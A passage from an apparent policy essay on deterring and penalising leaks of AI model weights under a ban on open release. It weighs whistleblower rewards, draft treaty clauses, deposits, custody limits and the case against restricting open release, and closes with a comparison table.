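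Large rewards also attract liars. An engineer could post the weights himself and then claim his manager had told him to. The enforcer should therefore pay only for evidence it can check, and never the person who posted the file. People who played a smaller part are harder to exclude, because they may know the most. For example, Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker who had helped a client of the Swiss bank UBS evade American tax, went to prison and later received $104 million for exposing the practice.

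Employees who speak up also need protection, because they may lose their careers and face lawsuits over trade secrets. Wasil and colleagues imagine a scenario in which worried staff at an AI company don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. They recommend hotlines with specialist staff and regular government interviews with employees. Interviews would be particularly useful for leaks, since an employee who would never call a hotline might still answer a direct question.

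### What draft AI agreements provide

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published one of the most detailed draft treaties on AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI is an American research organisation that advocates a halt to the development of AI much smarter than humans. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and place large groups of AI chips under international monitoring. It has no article on securing weights or on leaks.

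The omission partly follows from the aim, since there should be no new dangerous weights to leak if nobody may train a dangerous model. But the authors count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed the threshold by mid-2025. They accept that nobody can stop people from using the ones with published weights, and rely on chip monitoring to prevent extensive retraining. Nobody could stop people from using a closed model that leaked later, either, and removing its safeguards could take far less computation than the amount the draft would monitor.

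Several clauses come close to the subject:

- Training that breaks the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A presumption of release could use the same technique.
- The treaty's technical body may demand copies of models trained under its supervision. It must "maintain robust security practices", but the draft has no specific penalty if it loses them, and the body would be one more suspect after a leak.
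- National agencies must provide secure ways to report and contain accidental discoveries. This covers restricted research, not lost weights.
- Governments must protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. Agreements that forbid staff to speak would be void. The draft provides no payment, because it might look like "paying citizens to defect on their own countries".

Surprise inspections would need the agreement of both the United States and China, at least while those two are the only members of the executive council. Either could therefore block an inspection after a leak from its own laboratories. To prevent this, a clause on leaks would have to deny the suspected state a vote.

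Other proposals focus on training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The treaty described in *New AI safety treaty paper out* would require audits of developers' models and information security, and would let a network of national AI safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Those audits would create the kind of record a developer needs to rebut a presumption.

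Penalties are harder to design for states. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that great powers could not shut down one another's AI systems and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation is a poor defence against deniable leaks, because a state's reputation suffers only if others believe it was responsible. A state could instead place a deposit in a neutral country and lose it if its model weights leaked, whether or not anyone could establish responsibility. However, a great power might refuse to pay the deposit or threaten to leave the treaty if it lost the money.

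### The case against restricting open release

If open release should be legal, making a ban harder to evade only increases the harm the ban does. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions without other safeguards push people towards poorly governed models and less transparent suppliers, and leave poorer countries dependent on a few foreign companies. The paper compares weights to encryption software, which spreads instantly, rather than to centrifuges, and proposes regulating hardware instead.

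The history of encryption supports part of this, because a rule that depended on who had exported a program achieved little once anyone could download it. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a message encryption program, and an acquaintance put it on the internet. It soon spread abroad, although American law then treated strong encryption as a weapon that needed an export licence. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether Zimmermann had exported it illegally, then closed the case in 1996 without charges. The government had dropped most of the controls by 2000.

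The comparison with encryption is weaker for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because encryption mainly protects information. *Beyond the Binary* cautions that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far does not show that open models are safe, and it proposes tiered release based on demonstrated safety.

These arguments support a rule that covers only models whose release would add a serious danger. That would narrow the burdens on researchers and small firms. Whistleblower protection and prompt reporting are worth having even without a ban, because thefts of closed models would still matter.

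### The options in four cases

The options work better in combination. Custody limits reduce the number of suspects, which makes it easier for an honest developer to rebut the presumption. A deposit could secure the $1 billion charge for any leak, and the presumption would determine whether the developer owed the other $2 billion. Whistleblowers could supply evidence against a developer whose logs showed nothing suspicious.

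The table takes each option separately and assumes that a ban on open release is in force.

| Option | A recipient leaks | A customer's employee leaks | A foreign intelligence service steals and publishes the weights | The leadership wanted the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same penalty for leak and release | The developer pays in full and may try to sue the recipient | The developer pays in full and may try to sue the customer | The developer pays in full despite being robbed | The developer pays in full and gains nothing from the disguise |
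| Rebuttable presumption | The developer can escape if it vetted the recipient and kept good records | The developer can escape, but may need the customer's logs | The developer can escape unless the thief erased the logs | The developer usually pays, unless it used a recipient as cover |
| Custody limits | Prevent the leak if researchers work on the developer's servers | Prevent the leak if customers get no copy | Leave fewer places to attack, but not the developer's own store | Do not prevent the leak, but leave fewer people to blame |
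| Lower penalties for reporting | The developer has reason to report quickly | The customer has reason to report its employee | Help only if the developer notices the theft | Deter only if the reduced penalty exceeds the gain, though a participant may confess |
| Deposit | The developer loses it, or the recipient does if it lodged one | The developer loses it, or the customer does if it lodged one | The developer loses it despite being robbed | The developer loses it, which deters if the deposit exceeds the gain |
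| Whistleblower rewards and protection | Help only if a colleague knew | Help only if a colleague knew | May reveal ignored warnings, but probably not the thief | Offer the best chance of proving the decision |
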